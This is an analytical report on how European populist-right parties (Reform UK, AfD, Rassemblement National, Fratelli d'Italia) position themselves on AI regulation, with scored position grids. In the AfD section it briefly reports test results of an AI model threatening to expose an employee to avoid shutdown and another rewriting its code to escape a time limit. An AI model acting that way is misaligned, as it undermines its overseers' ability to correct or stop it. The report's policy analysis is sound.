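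Two smaller parties are pressing Burnham from the other side. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the question about Anthropic and the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Greens published a five-point plan that included a worldwide body to oversee AI development and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. A party source called a crackdown on technology companies a new political priority, according to Radio Royal's *Greens propose AI crackdown in new policy push after existential warnings*.

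Reform also has a competitor on its right, Restore Britain, led by former Reform MP Rupert Lowe. South China Morning Post's *New UK party emerges as a threat to Farage* (2026) described it as a harder-line splinter party that threatened Reform's momentum. The rivalry gives Farage a reason to focus on immigration, where he could lose voters to Lowe, rather than on AI safety, which neither of them has used to win votes.

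Journalists have begun to look for a party divide on AI, as in PoliticsHome's 4 December article *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026). So far, divisions are clearer within the parties than between them, as a letter to Burnham in September showed.

### The Sobel letter

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in Britain. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities at almost everything. The campaign group ControlAI, which considers such systems a threat to human survival, drafted the bill. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel argued that nobody could control a superintelligence built with methods like today's, and that it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. He wants a British ban followed by an international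 one.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to seek a treaty. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed, as did the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, Liberal Democrats and members of the Scottish National Party. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Without government support it had little chance, because backbenchers' bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

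It is unconfirmed whether any Reform politician signed the letter. Stan names none, but says the signatories come from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP "among others".

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. In spring 2026, its published supporters included three Conservative MPs, John Whittingdale, Desmond Swayne and Bob Blackman, and Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, but no Reform MPs. By July, more than 125 lawmakers supported the campaign, according to Fortune (2026).

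It would be easy to make too much of Reform's absence. A study of the campaign by lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counted 93 supporters at Westminster in May, divided almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. That makes about 47 of 650 MPs, or 7%. Reform had about eight MPs at the time. If each of them had been exactly as likely to sign as any other MP, there would still have been a 55% chance that none did. The absence is therefore almost no evidence that Reform's MPs are more hostile than others. (The study's authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which matters more for their praise of the campaign than for the count.)

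The Conservative names are more informative because Badenoch warns against overregulation while some of her own MPs and peers ask for binding rules. The Labour government also rejected a Labour MP's bill. You cannot yet infer much about a British politician's view of frontier models from their party, so the issue is not partisan in Britain.

MPs may have to put their views on record in a vote. In March 2026 Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. The 11 co-sponsors came from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru. The bill was still before Parliament on 30 November, when the government promised its own amendment on the security of public services. A recorded vote on the emergency shutdown powers would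 be better evidence of Reform's position than anything the party has done on AI so far.

### Will Reform oppose what Burnham supports?

One view is that Burnham has made Reform's opposition more likely by adopting the issue himself. Farage presents Labour as the party of an out-of-touch establishment, and Burnham's plan has several features that Farage usually attacks. It relies on an international agreement and on independent experts, and Burnham announced it after private talks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The history of the net zero target suggests that a broad consensus may not protect AI safety. MPs approved the target in 2019 without a vote, but three years later Farage was campaigning for a referendum on it, and Reform now wants to abolish it.

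The other view is that Reform has nothing to oppose, because there is no government bill on frontier models, no new regulator and no cost to any voter. Sobel's bill is a poor target because Labour ministers reject it too. Reform would struggle to accuse Burnham of over-regulating AI while Reynolds is explaining why a law would not work.

The history of the Online Safety Act supports the second view, at least for now. Reform built its campaign around the Act in 2025, nearly two years after Parliament passed it, when millions of people suddenly had to prove their age. The age checks gave Farage an issue that voters had seen for themselves. A G20 compact on human control of AI would give him much less to campaign on, unless it led to rules that people noticed.

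Farage could also oppose Burnham without opposing safety rules, though the first view assumes otherwise. He could just as easily say that Labour is doing too little, or that it lets Californian companies decide what happens to British jobs. Davey and the Greens already make similar criticisms. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said had been "enabled using AI tools", would let Reform attack the government's competence without taking a position on AI.

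Reform will probably say little of consequence about AI safety until the government proposes a law. If a bill gave a public body the power to block a frontier model, Reform would more likely than not vote against it. But the party would vote against most Labour bills, so Farage's stated reasons would matter more than the vote, especially whether he objected to the power itself or to the people who would hold it.

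### Reform's row in the position grid

Reform UK's entry for frontier models is "silent, 0". Towler's post would count as "for limits, 1" if he had written it on the party's behalf, but he was writing for himself.

The entry for general AI regulation is the most debatable. The pledge to replace the UK GDPR is official policy and would probably remove people's right to challenge automated decisions, which justifies "against, 2". But Farage and Jenrick were talking about paperwork for small businesses and may not have considered the effect on recruitment or credit software. If Reform published a draft law that kept the right to a human review, the entry would change to "silent, 0".

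The entry for data centres is based on Farage's remark about energy and leaves out what Reform's councillors do locally. The entry for work is empty because the party's leading figures have no known position on how AI will affect jobs.

| Question | Reform UK | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for frontier models | Silent, 0 | No known statement by the party or its leading figures |
| General AI regulation | Against, 2 | Pledge to replace the UK GDPR, which covers automated decisions |
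| Big Tech and speech law | Against, 2 | Pledge to repeal the Online Safety Act |
| Data centres | Against, 1 | Farage's call for more energy to supply them |
| AI and work | Silent, 0 | No known statement by the party or its leading figures |

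## Alternative für Deutschland

The AfD has written far more about AI than Reform has. Between June 2024 and June 2026, its group in the Bundestag, the German parliament, tabled at least four motions on AI and sent the government thirty questions about AI systems that act on their own. The other parties vote down almost everything the AfD proposes, so the motions had little chance of becoming policy. But the papers from 2025 and 2026 are official party texts, because the group's leaders, Alice Weidel and Tino Chrupalla, signed them on behalf of all its members.

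As in the European Parliament, a few specialists lead this work, so the papers may not reflect Weidel's own views. Robin Jünger, who handled the German law on the AI Act for the group, has been the first or second signatory of every one of those papers since 2025.

### Ten demands

The fullest statement of the party's AI policy is *Deutschland in die KI-Zukunft bringen* ("Bringing Germany into the AI future"), a motion of 9 June 2026 that makes ten demands of the government (Jünger, Rupp and colleagues, 2026).

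| | Demand | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restart nuclear power, keep coal, and lift sanctions on Russia and other energy exporters | Energy |
| 2 | Plan energy supply and data centres together | Energy |
| 3 | Cut EU bureaucracy by at least 80%, or create a new organisation that secures access to the single market | Deregulation |
| 4 | Harden IT infrastructure and build AI defences | Security |
| 5 | Draw up a strategy, led by the Chancellery, for industry, medicine, transport, cities, policing and automated administration | State planning |
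| 6 | Encourage insurers and pension funds to invest in start-ups | Capital |
| 7 | Put innovation, digital sovereignty and technological leadership first in the national AI strategy, and budget for them | State funding |
| 8 | Set ethical limits without exceptions, with a human always taking the final decision | Limits on use |
| 9 | Reward universities for AI work when awarding excellence funding | Research |
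| 10 | Choose mainly domestic suppliers more often for the armed forces, federal police and other security agencies | Sovereignty |

The most radical items are older AfD policies with AI as a new justification. In its programme for the February 2025 election, the party already wanted to bring back nuclear power and have the sanctions on Russia lifted. It also wanted to replace the EU with a looser union of nations around a common market, which is roughly the "new organisation" in the third demand.

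That demand is also the vaguest. Jünger and his colleagues do not list the rules that make up the 80% or name the AI Act, although they complain about a "proliferating package" of EU bureaucracy on AI. A cut that large would almost certainly affect the Act, but it is unclear whether it would remove the duties on frontier models, the rules on recruitment software or both.

The eighth demand is the only one that would restrict AI, and its wording is stricter than the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not require a person to make every final decision. Read literally, the AfD's rule would stop an AI system from approving even a routine application by itself, which is hard to reconcile with the automated administration in the fifth demand. The rule also has little to do with frontier risk, because requiring human sign-off does not help if a model misbehaves during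 testing or someone uses it to plan a cyberattack.

The motion does not address testing frontier models or losing control of them, even though its signatories have noticed how fast the technology is moving. They write that global companies now use partly automated means to reach, at short intervals, milestones that no human could reach. The AfD concludes that Germany must use the momentum or lose its say in the digital future.

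### The questions of July 2025

Eleven months earlier, some of the same MPs had treated loss of control as an urgent problem. In July 2025, Jünger, Rupp and colleagues (2025) submitted *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* ("Risks from autonomous behaviour of AI systems"), a *Kleine Anfrage*, or set of written questions that the government has to answer. It began with two experiments. In one, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional employee's private life to avoid a shutdown. It did so in 84% of runs of a test that Anthropic had designed to elicit such behaviour. In the other, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI rewrote its own code to get round a time limit.

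The MPs then asked whether the government was considering:

- a moratorium on AI that might modify itself, until comprehensive laws and ethical rules exist;
- a special licence for systems with human-like autonomy;
- compulsory isolation of experimental systems, so that they cannot spread;
- independent risk analysis before the approval of new models;
- a duty to report on systems that learn or change themselves autonomously.

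This is close to what campaigners for AI safety rules ask for. However, the AfD only asked whether the government planned a moratorium and did not say that it wanted one. It did support some milder measures, namely more public money for AI that is safe by design and national guidelines on self-modifying systems. It also wanted Germany to build up its AI supervision faster, with enough staff and equipment to carry out audits.

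The German government revealed little of its position on a moratorium. Its *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025) answers the question by pointing to the AI Act and the AI Office. Germany planned no rules of its own for AI models.

There are reasons not to make too much of the paper. The AfD submits hundreds of these questionnaires a year, and opposition parties use them to gather information and embarrass ministers. The MPs also seem not to have known the law well, since they put self-modifying systems among the Act's high-risk or banned uses and overlooked its chapter on general-purpose models. None of the three later motions described here takes up the moratorium, the licence or the reporting duty.

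Still, the AfD's digital specialists know the argument that AI could become uncontrollable, and they used it in the party's name in the questions. The party therefore does not regard it as a left-wing scare story.

### The vote on Germany's AI law

In June 2026 the party had a chance to support the supervision it had asked for, in a German bill implementing the EU's AI Act. The Act requires every member state to name the authorities that will enforce its rules. The bill gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and telecoms networks. It also provided for a complaints office and a facility where start-ups can test products.

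Jünger attacked the bill at its first reading on 20 March. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 66. Sitzung* (2026) records him calling it dutifully completed homework for Brussels and the complaints office an "AI agony box". He objected that it would create 43 new federal posts and cost the federal government and the states nearly €50 million a year without paying for a single developer.

The committee held its decisive meeting on 10 June, the day after the date on the ten-point motion. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the AfD voted against the bill and against the governing parties' amendment to it. The party argued that the law would create a bloated bureaucracy, split responsibility between six federal authorities and 16 state ones, and leave the states to pay their own costs. The amendment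 included a review, within three years, of whether the new structure was keeping bureaucracy low.

The full Bundestag passed the bill the next day. The Bundestag's minutes (2026) record no roll call, so the committee vote is the clearest evidence of the AfD's position. The Bundesgesetzblatt published the law on 28 July as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

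The AfD's vote alone does not show that it wanted less regulation. The Greens also voted against the bill, because they thought the supervision too weak and short of resources. The AfD's reasons put it on the opposite side from the Greens, as does its vote with the governing parties in a Bundestag committee to reject a Green motion for enough staff at the Bundesnetzagentur.

Jünger's complaint about 43 posts is difficult to reconcile with his position in July 2025, less than a year earlier, when he wanted well-staffed authorities. His defenders could say that he objected to a scattered structure rather than to supervision, and that one national authority would have been cheaper and stronger. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, also worried about fragmentation. It welcomed the law but warned that Germany could end up with 16 interpretations of the same rules. But the AfD's motion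 of the previous day contains no proposal for one national authority, or for any other kind.

The AfD's hostility to Brussels cannot fully explain the vote, because the new posts are in a German agency under a German minister. If the party thinks 43 officials are too many to oversee recruitment and credit software, it might well consider a national institute for testing frontier models excessive too. This is an inference, since this law leaves frontier models to the AI Office and the AfD has never had to vote on such an institute.

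The party may soon have to apply the law it opposed, because Germany's states supervise some of the AI that their own public bodies use. If Siegmund becomes premier of Saxony-Anhalt, his government will have to decide how seriously to take that supervision, and its decision would be the first evidence of how the AfD handles AI rules in office.

### American rules without American companies

On 26 November 2025 Edgar Naujok, an AfD member of the digital committee, praised Donald Trump for loosening AI rules. Ground News' *Germany Must Not Captivate Itself at Ai* (2025) carries part of his press release in machine translation ("captivate" should presumably read "shackle"). He said Trump was showing a courage in AI that Germans did not even dare to imagine. Four months earlier, Naujok had signed the questions about a moratorium.

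The June 2026 motion also praises Washington, crediting Trump's AI Action Plan with preparing America for technological leadership. It warns that Germany is becoming a "digital colony" that pays foreigners a great deal for technology and gives up control of its data.

Deregulation and independence from American companies are compatible goals if one accepts the AfD's account of how the dependence arose. In that account, American companies won because Germany closed its nuclear plants, the EU overburdened start-ups with paperwork, and investors went elsewhere. On this view, America is a rival to imitate, deregulation is the way to independence, and the blame falls on the German government and the EU rather than on American companies.

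The AfD used to be harder on the technology companies. In a June 2024 motion, *Entschließungsantrag*, Benkstein, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) warned that the market power of non-European technology firms could turn into political power. They cited the firms' lobbying and the many proceedings against them for breaking national and European law. The American right usually treats European fines as an attack on American business, whereas the AfD used them as evidence against the companies. The AfD objected to the AI Act partly on the grounds that the Act would not break these companies' dominance.

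In its 2024 motion, the AfD mostly proposed public computing power. It called for a specialised AI supercomputing centre, at an estimated cost of €300 million plus €20 million a year, and for publicly funded computing centres to reserve at least half their capacity for business. For comparison, it cited a far larger centre planned by xAI, the company of Elon Musk, who endorsed the AfD that December. The party also wanted researchers who left for foreign AI companies to repay part of the cost of their training. On regulation, it only wanted the government to prepare for a possible revision of the AI Act, in case the law hindered innovation.

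By March 2026 the party wanted an "AI Airbus", after the aircraft maker that European governments built up to compete with Boeing. Jünger, Höchst and colleagues (2026), in *Technologische Souveränität durch deutsches Fachwissen sichern* ("Securing technological sovereignty through German expertise"), proposed a publicly coordinated European project under German leadership. It would develop language models, data infrastructure and computing capacity exclusively under European legal oversight. The government would also:

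- raise research spending from 3.1% of GDP in 2023 to 4% by 2028;
- block non-European takeovers of research-intensive firms in key technologies;
- prefer European digital products in public purchasing;
- shorten permit times for AI projects and speed up the approval of digital technology.

The research target alone would require roughly €37 billion more a year in public and private spending, based on the size of Germany's economy in 2023. That is more than 700 times the supervision costs that Jünger called wasteful the same week.

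The two aims start to conflict here. The AfD wants public buyers to favour products that comply with EU law and data protection rules. This preference is a barrier to American suppliers only while those rules exist, and an 80% cut could remove much of it. Screening takeovers also requires officials and paperwork, and causes delays. The AI Act's heaviest duties fall mostly on American and Chinese developers, so abolishing them would help American companies more than the average German start-up, which was never subject to them.

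Judging by the number of demands, the AfD seems to put independence ahead of cutting rules. Only one of its ten demands in June and one of its eight in March are mainly about cutting rules. Most of the others would have the state spend, buy, plan or protect. The AfD's votes suggest the opposite, but an opposition party mostly votes on government proposals, and the government proposed a supervision law rather than an AI Airbus. The party's wording was also stronger on cutting rules. In June it wanted to cut at least 80% of EU bureaucracy, but asked only that security agencies choose domestic suppliers "more often".

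If the AfD had to choose, it would probably give up regulation before independence, because scrapping rules requires no spending and fits what it says about Brussels on other subjects, while building a German AI industry would take years and tens of billions of euros. On frontier models, though, the party could either attack the AI Office as a foreign regulator or demand that Germans rather than Californians control the models that German authorities rely on.

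### Is anyone in the party uneasy?

No prominent AfD politician is known to have broken with the party line on AI. There are only hints of caution, mostly about what the state might do with digital technology.

In *Erweiterung der Zuständigkeiten des neuen Bundesministeriums für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (December 2025) fully welcomed Germany's new digital ministry and wanted it to take charge of funding AI start-ups. They also insisted that citizens always be able to deal with the state offline, with no loss of quality. The AfD makes a similar case for cash and against a digital euro. It would presumably oppose a compulsory digital identity for the same reason, but that is the party's position rather than a dissenting one.

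The AfD was slightly inconsistent in its votes on a 21-point Greens resolution that included a ban on AI-based facial recognition in public places. Its members voted against the resolution in the digital, interior, labour and culture committees but abstained in the legal affairs committee. The abstention may have reflected doubts about facial recognition, or it may have concerned any of the other 20 points. In its own June motion, the party asks for modern "security and order systems", so the AfD, like Farage, does not object to state surveillance as such.

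The AfD is enthusiastic about automation, and its motions promote self-driving transport without mentioning drivers. If that changes, the shift will most likely come from the wing around Björn Höcke in the east, which wants a more protective welfare state than Weidel's economic liberals do. A politician from that wing could argue against AI companies on behalf of German workers without leaving the party's mainstream, though there is no sign of this yet.

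### The AfD's row in the position grid

The entry for frontier models was 0 based on the European Parliament votes alone, and the July 2025 questions raise it to "for limits, 1". An official text would normally score 2, but in these questions the party asks about licensing and a moratorium without taking a position on either. A motion that demanded either would raise the score.

The party's entry on general AI regulation stays at "against, 3", and is now supported by a national vote. On speech law, the party introduced a bill in June 2026 to abolish the special offence of insulting or defaming politicians. It has also described EU rules on labelling political advertising as the "targeted elimination of political competitors", according to Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper. The entry on data centres is based on the party's demands for energy and faster permits, and a separate motion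 on small reactors reinforces those demands.

| Question | AfD | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for frontier models | For limits, 1 | Questions of July 2025 on self-modifying AI, with no later demand |
| General AI regulation | Against, 3 | Votes on the digital omnibus and on Germany's AI law |
| Big Tech and speech law | Against, 2 | Bill to abolish the offence of insulting politicians |
| Data centres | Against, 2 | Motions for more energy and faster permits |
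| AI and work | Silent, 0 | No known position on jobs lost to AI |

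## Rassemblement National

Marine Le Pen set out her AI policy on 4 December 2026, in a televised debate with four other presidential candidates. She wanted the state to support French AI companies through public contracts and a sovereign fund, and to exempt them from the GDPR and the AI Act, according to Business AM's *L'IA, un enjeu majeur de l'élection présidentielle française de 2027* (2026). Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, an RN deputy who specialises in digital policy, had already listed the same measures in February 2025, in a question to the government published in the Assemblée nationale's *Souveraineté en matière d’intelligence artificielle*.

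There is less evidence of RN's views on AI outside these economic proposals. In September 2026, when Le Pen and Bardella published *Communiqué de Marine Le Pen et Jordan Bardella sur la détérioration* (2026), a statement on European security, the party still presented its June 2024 programme on its website as its plan for government. Jordan Bardella, whom Le Pen would make prime minister, has no known statement of his own on AI policy, though he gives so many interviews that one may exist. His name appears with those of RN's other MEPs in the proceedings of a 2023 conference in Paris, the Fondation Patriots for Europe's *Relever le défi de l’intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2025), but that is weak evidence of his views.

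### Exemptions for French companies

Lopez-Liguori called the EU's rules a "regulatory prison" and said that strategic French companies should be able to opt out of the GDPR and the AI Act, but he did not ask for the repeal of either law. The exemption would work as a subsidy for French companies, since their American competitors would presumably still have to pay to comply. The AfD's plan to cut rules for everyone would help American companies most, a problem RN's version avoids.

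Le Pen could not exempt a company from the AI Act on her own, although the Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security. If other governments refused to amend it, she would have to break EU law and wait for the Commission to take France to court. Other governments would want exemptions for their own companies. If the Act bound only foreign companies, the United States would probably retaliate.

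The demand could affect frontier models, although no RN politician is known to have presented it that way. Mistral, France's best-known developer of general-purpose models, is an obvious candidate for "strategic" status. An exemption from the whole Act would free Mistral from the duties on general-purpose models, including any required testing. France would then apply stricter rules to imported models than to its own.

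RN's hostility to EU rules is also selective. The party helped pass the AI Act in March 2024 and later began trying to loosen it. In January 2026, at a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff* (2026), Lopez-Liguori complained that France was two years late in writing NIS 2, an EU cybersecurity directive, into French law. The directive will impose security requirements on 15,000 French organisations. Hackers had just broken into the national employment service and two ministries, and Lopez-Liguori wanted to know when the directive would be written into law.

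### An old French policy

The French state has long supported a national computer industry. Charles de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966, after General Electric had taken control of the computer maker Bull and the US government had blocked the sale of a supercomputer for French nuclear research. Emmanuel Macron's support for Mistral belongs to the same tradition, and so do RN's most developed proposals on AI.

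The sovereign fund would direct French people's savings into the sectors that most need money. Lopez-Liguori compared it to Norway's fund, which invests oil revenue rather than people's savings, and only outside Norway. Savers in RN's fund would bear the losses if French AI companies failed, unless the state guaranteed their money. Business AM gives no amount for RN's fund. Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister under Macron, proposed €200 billion of public and private money over ten years.

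Lopez-Liguori wanted public contracts to favour French and European companies. Le Pen emphasised French ones and argued that the EU's slow search for consensus should not hold France back. The difference matters because EU law generally forbids a French ministry from preferring a French bidder to a German one. A preference for European companies is more realistic, and Macron's government is already working on it.

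RN also criticises the state's current suppliers. At the January hearing, Lopez-Liguori said France was becoming an American "digital colony". He objected that the domestic intelligence service had renewed its contract with the American data company Palantir, and that Microsoft was still involved in the Health Data Hub, the national platform for medical data. The French cybersecurity agency had also given its security label for sensitive data to S3NS, a cloud service that the French defence company Thales developed with Google. Lopez-Liguori asked what such a label was worth. The minister, Anne Le Hénanff, replied that Thales owned 95% of S3NS.

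This is the closest RN has come to the tech-sceptic path. But Lopez-Liguori objected to the suppliers' nationality and proposed buying from French or European suppliers instead. He did not ask for limits on what AI companies may build.

Not all of his colleagues share his suspicion. Édouard Jordan, another RN deputy, argued in a written question that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, should not slow the spread of new technology in Europe. He wanted the government to seek clarity on how the law applies to AI features. Most of the companies it covers are American, so Jordan was in effect asking for easier access to the products that Lopez-Liguori wants the state to replace.

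### Workers and artists

RN has so far expressed its concern for workers only in remarks. In the December debate, Le Pen said that AI would raise productivity considerably and that ministries did not have enough of it, according to LCP's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). She added that she wanted to use it to make civil servants "much more effective", not to force them out.

The promise would commit Le Pen to little. Édouard Philippe, another former prime minister, answered that nobody dismisses civil servants, who have strong job protection in France. According to LCP, she did not rule out leaving posts empty when people retire, which is how her rivals on the right would make most of their cuts.

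She is not known to have offered private-sector workers any protection from automation. At the employers' federation's annual conference in August 2026, she argued for more robots and digital technology in companies, according to FW.MEDIA's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026). The party is comfortable with the technology itself, and in June it announced a chatbot to help its campaign staff, European Pravda reported in *У партії Ле Пен створять чат-бот з ШІ для кращої ефективності роботи* (2026).

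A copyright bill may show whether RN would protect artists. *After the Senate, the Darcos AI Bill Faces Its True Test* (Szczepanski, April 2026) described a proposal that would make it easier for authors to act against AI developers. In certain circumstances, the law would presume that a developer had used a work, without the author having to prove it. A Senate committee had backed the bill unanimously, but the vote shows almost nothing about RN, which had only a handful of senators. RN has the largest single group in the National Assembly, so its votes could decide the result there. Its position on the bill is not established. The choice would be awkward because stronger rights for French authors would also raise costs for Mistral.

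### Frontier risk

Le Pen, Bardella and Lopez-Liguori have made no known statements about losing control of AI or about testing frontier models before release. Lopez-Liguori raised neither subject in his two interventions in the Assembly. RN has more than a hundred deputies, who submit thousands of written questions, and a deputy may have raised these subjects, as the AfD's specialists did in Germany. But they are not part of the party's usual case on AI.

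RN could support testing without conceding anything to Brussels. France set up its own AI evaluation institute, INESIA, in early 2025, and a nationalist party could demand that French officials, rather than the Commission, examine American models. Lopez-Liguori's complaint about the S3NS label suggests that he would accept strict technical checks by a French agency, at least on foreign suppliers. The complaint is only a hint, because checking who can read French data is very different from checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

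### Would opposing AI rules set RN apart?

All five candidates in the December debate called for "sovereign" AI, but they disagreed about taxing it and about EU digital rules, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*. The table draws on accounts by Business AM and LCP.

| Candidate | EU digital rules | National or European AI | Civil service jobs |
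|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Le Pen (RN) | Exemptions from the GDPR and AI Act | National | No forced dismissals |
| Bruno Retailleau (Les Républicains, centre-right) | Exemptions from the GDPR and AI Act | National | 150,000 posts left unfilled, 150,000 redeployed |
| Édouard Philippe (Horizons, centre-right) | Simplify, but keep essential protections | European, through agreements between states | Somewhat fewer |
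| Gabriel Attal (Renaissance, Macron's party) | Not established | European | Not established |
| Raphaël Glucksmann (Socialists and Place publique) | Not established | European | No cuts |

Le Pen and Retailleau held almost the same positions on rules and sovereignty. Retailleau is not hostile to American products, since he describes himself in *Sur l'IA, nous avons une fenêtre de tir de deux ans* (Retailleau, 2026) as a daily user of ChatGPT and Claude. Philippe's party, Horizons, also argued that "excessive" rules had left Europe behind the United States and China (Horizons, 2025). But one of its deputies, Isabelle Rauch, praised the AI Act in the Assemblée nationale as the world's reference.

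Macron's record leaves RN even less room to campaign for deregulation. In November 2023 his government joined Germany and Italy in trying to weaken what became the AI Act's chapter on frontier models, proposing that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. RN has done nothing comparable. After negotiators agreed on binding duties that December, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. Le Pen could attack the Act as a foreign law, but she could hardly claim that Macron had ignored its cost to French companies.

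Complaints about dependence on America are just as common. At the January hearing, a deputy from La France Insoumise, Jean-Luc Mélenchon's party, described a "techno-feudalism" in which France was a vassal of Silicon Valley. A Green deputy accused Macron of selling French health data to Microsoft, in nearly the same words Lopez-Liguori had used a year earlier.

Macron's allies adopted the theme in June 2026, when the Trump administration temporarily cut non-Americans off from Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model. Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's party, asked how the French would feel if their nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Trump, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*. The government's answer was more investment in sovereign AI and "intelligent" regulation.

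A candidate who promised to protect French workers from automation would have no competitor on the right. Among RN's rivals there, Retailleau presents AI as a cure for bureaucracy. Sarah Knafo of Reconquête, a party to RN's right, went much further at a debate in Marseille in September. According to *IA*, in the left-wing magazine Regards, she saw a chance to remove 800,000 civil servants and replace some care work, especially work done by foreigners. At the same debate, RN's Alexandre Loubet talked about specialising in fields where France is strong, such as robotics.

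The party would have plenty of competition on the left. Glucksmann wants AI and robots to help pay for the welfare state. Mélenchon proposes to regulate the AI sector, although Hadjadji (2026), in *Mélenchon et l'IA*, asks whether that is too timid for a party that promises a break with the present system. Of these politicians, the Socialist leader, Olivier Faure, came closest to AI safety policy when he called in Marseille for an international panel of scientists like the one on climate change and an authority able to evaluate the risks of AI systems.

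Le Pen could take up the issue without copying the left by blaming Brussels and Silicon Valley together. A smaller nationalist party, Debout la France (2025), has already done this, accusing the European Commission of trading away French people's data while handing Europe's digital needs to American companies. In that account, regulators and technology companies belong to the same elite, so voters can oppose both.

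But she has reasons not to. Her economic argument relies on AI raising productivity, and she has been making it to employers whose support she wants. A tax on automation would also fall on the French companies her fund is supposed to help. Before the spring election, she is more likely to talk about French AI than about limits on it.

If AI becomes a partisan issue in France, the divide may run between left and right rather than between RN and everyone else. Regards summed up the Marseille debate that way, with the left wanting more regulation and the right wanting to let entrepreneurs work. RN would then be on the same side as Retailleau, and probably Philippe.

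### RN's row in the position grid

The entry for general AI regulation stays at "mixed, 3", but RN's statements since 2025 all point towards exemptions. A government bill to exempt French companies would change the entry to "against".

RN's call for exemptions does not count under "frontier models", because the party has not said whether the exemptions would cover testing. An official text that exempted Mistral from testing duties would change the entry to "against, 2".

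Virginie Joron, an RN MEP, co-hosted a conference in May 2025 on the threat she thinks the Digital Services Act poses to free expression. The entry for data centres is empty because Lopez-Liguori objected to Macron seeking foreign money for AI investment, not to building data centres.

| Question | RN | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for frontier models | Silent, 0 | No known statement by the party or its leading figures |
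| General AI regulation | Mixed, 3 | Vote for the AI Act in 2024, attempts to loosen it in 2026 |
| Big Tech and speech law | Against, 1 | Joron on the Digital Services Act, Jordan on the Digital Markets Act |
| Data centres | Silent, 0 | No known position on local objections |
| AI and work | Mixed, 1 | Le Pen for robots in companies (August 2026) and against forced dismissals of civil servants (December 2026) |

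## Fratelli d'Italia and other populist-right parties that have governed

Giorgia Meloni has been Italy's prime minister since October 2022, so Fratelli d'Italia (FdI) has had to make AI policy, which Rassemblement National and the AfD can only propose. Her government helped negotiate the EU's AI Act and then wrote the first national AI law in an EU country. Meloni talks about the dangers of AI more often than the leaders of the other three main parties do, but the Italian law is much milder than her speeches.

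### Italy's AI law

Meloni's cabinet approved the bill in April 2024, and it needed three readings in parliament (Fotina, *AI, final go-ahead from the Senate*). The Senate passed it on 17 September 2025 by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions (ADVANT Nctm, *Italy has its law on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The totals aren't broken down by party, but since it was a government bill, the votes in favour almost certainly came from FdI, the Lega and Forza Italia, and most of those against from the centre-left and the Five Star Movement.

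Law 132/2025 (Italian Parliament, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) changes almost nothing for developers of frontier models. It creates no duties for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. Italy had limited room to go further, because the Act sets common rules for the whole single market, and the Commission had asked for changes to the draft in November 2024.

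The Italian rules mostly concern how people use AI:

- Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use it. Those aged 14 to 17 can agree to the processing of their own data if the information they get is clear.
- Employers must tell workers when they use it in managing them. An observatory at the labour ministry will study its effect on jobs, with no extra money.
- Doctors always take the final decision on treatment, and judges on facts, evidence and the law. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only as support, and must tell their clients.
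- Anyone who harms a person by spreading a convincing AI-made fake of their face or voice without consent faces one to five years in prison.

Some of these provisions are weaker than they look. The rule on children, for example, does not specify how companies should check users' ages. The law also exempts the armed forces, the intelligence services and some police work. ASIS International reports that, alongside the law, the government authorised €1 billion of investment in small and medium-sized AI and cybersecurity companies.

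Two agencies that answer to the government enforce the rules. According to Inside Privacy's *Italy adopts artificial intelligence law*, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) is the notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems. The National Cybersecurity Agency carries out inspections, while the data protection and communications regulators keep a supporting role, as Mondaq's *New Italian legislation on artificial intelligence* explains.

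The data protection authority, which is independent of the government, had wanted to be the main supervisor. In March 2023 it had shown that it was willing to act against a large developer by ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month, and Matteo Salvini, the Lega's leader and one of Meloni's deputies, called the order disproportionate. The opposition later objected that the new supervisors were too close to ministers, so its vote against the law, like the German Greens' vote against Germany's, does not show that it wanted less regulation.

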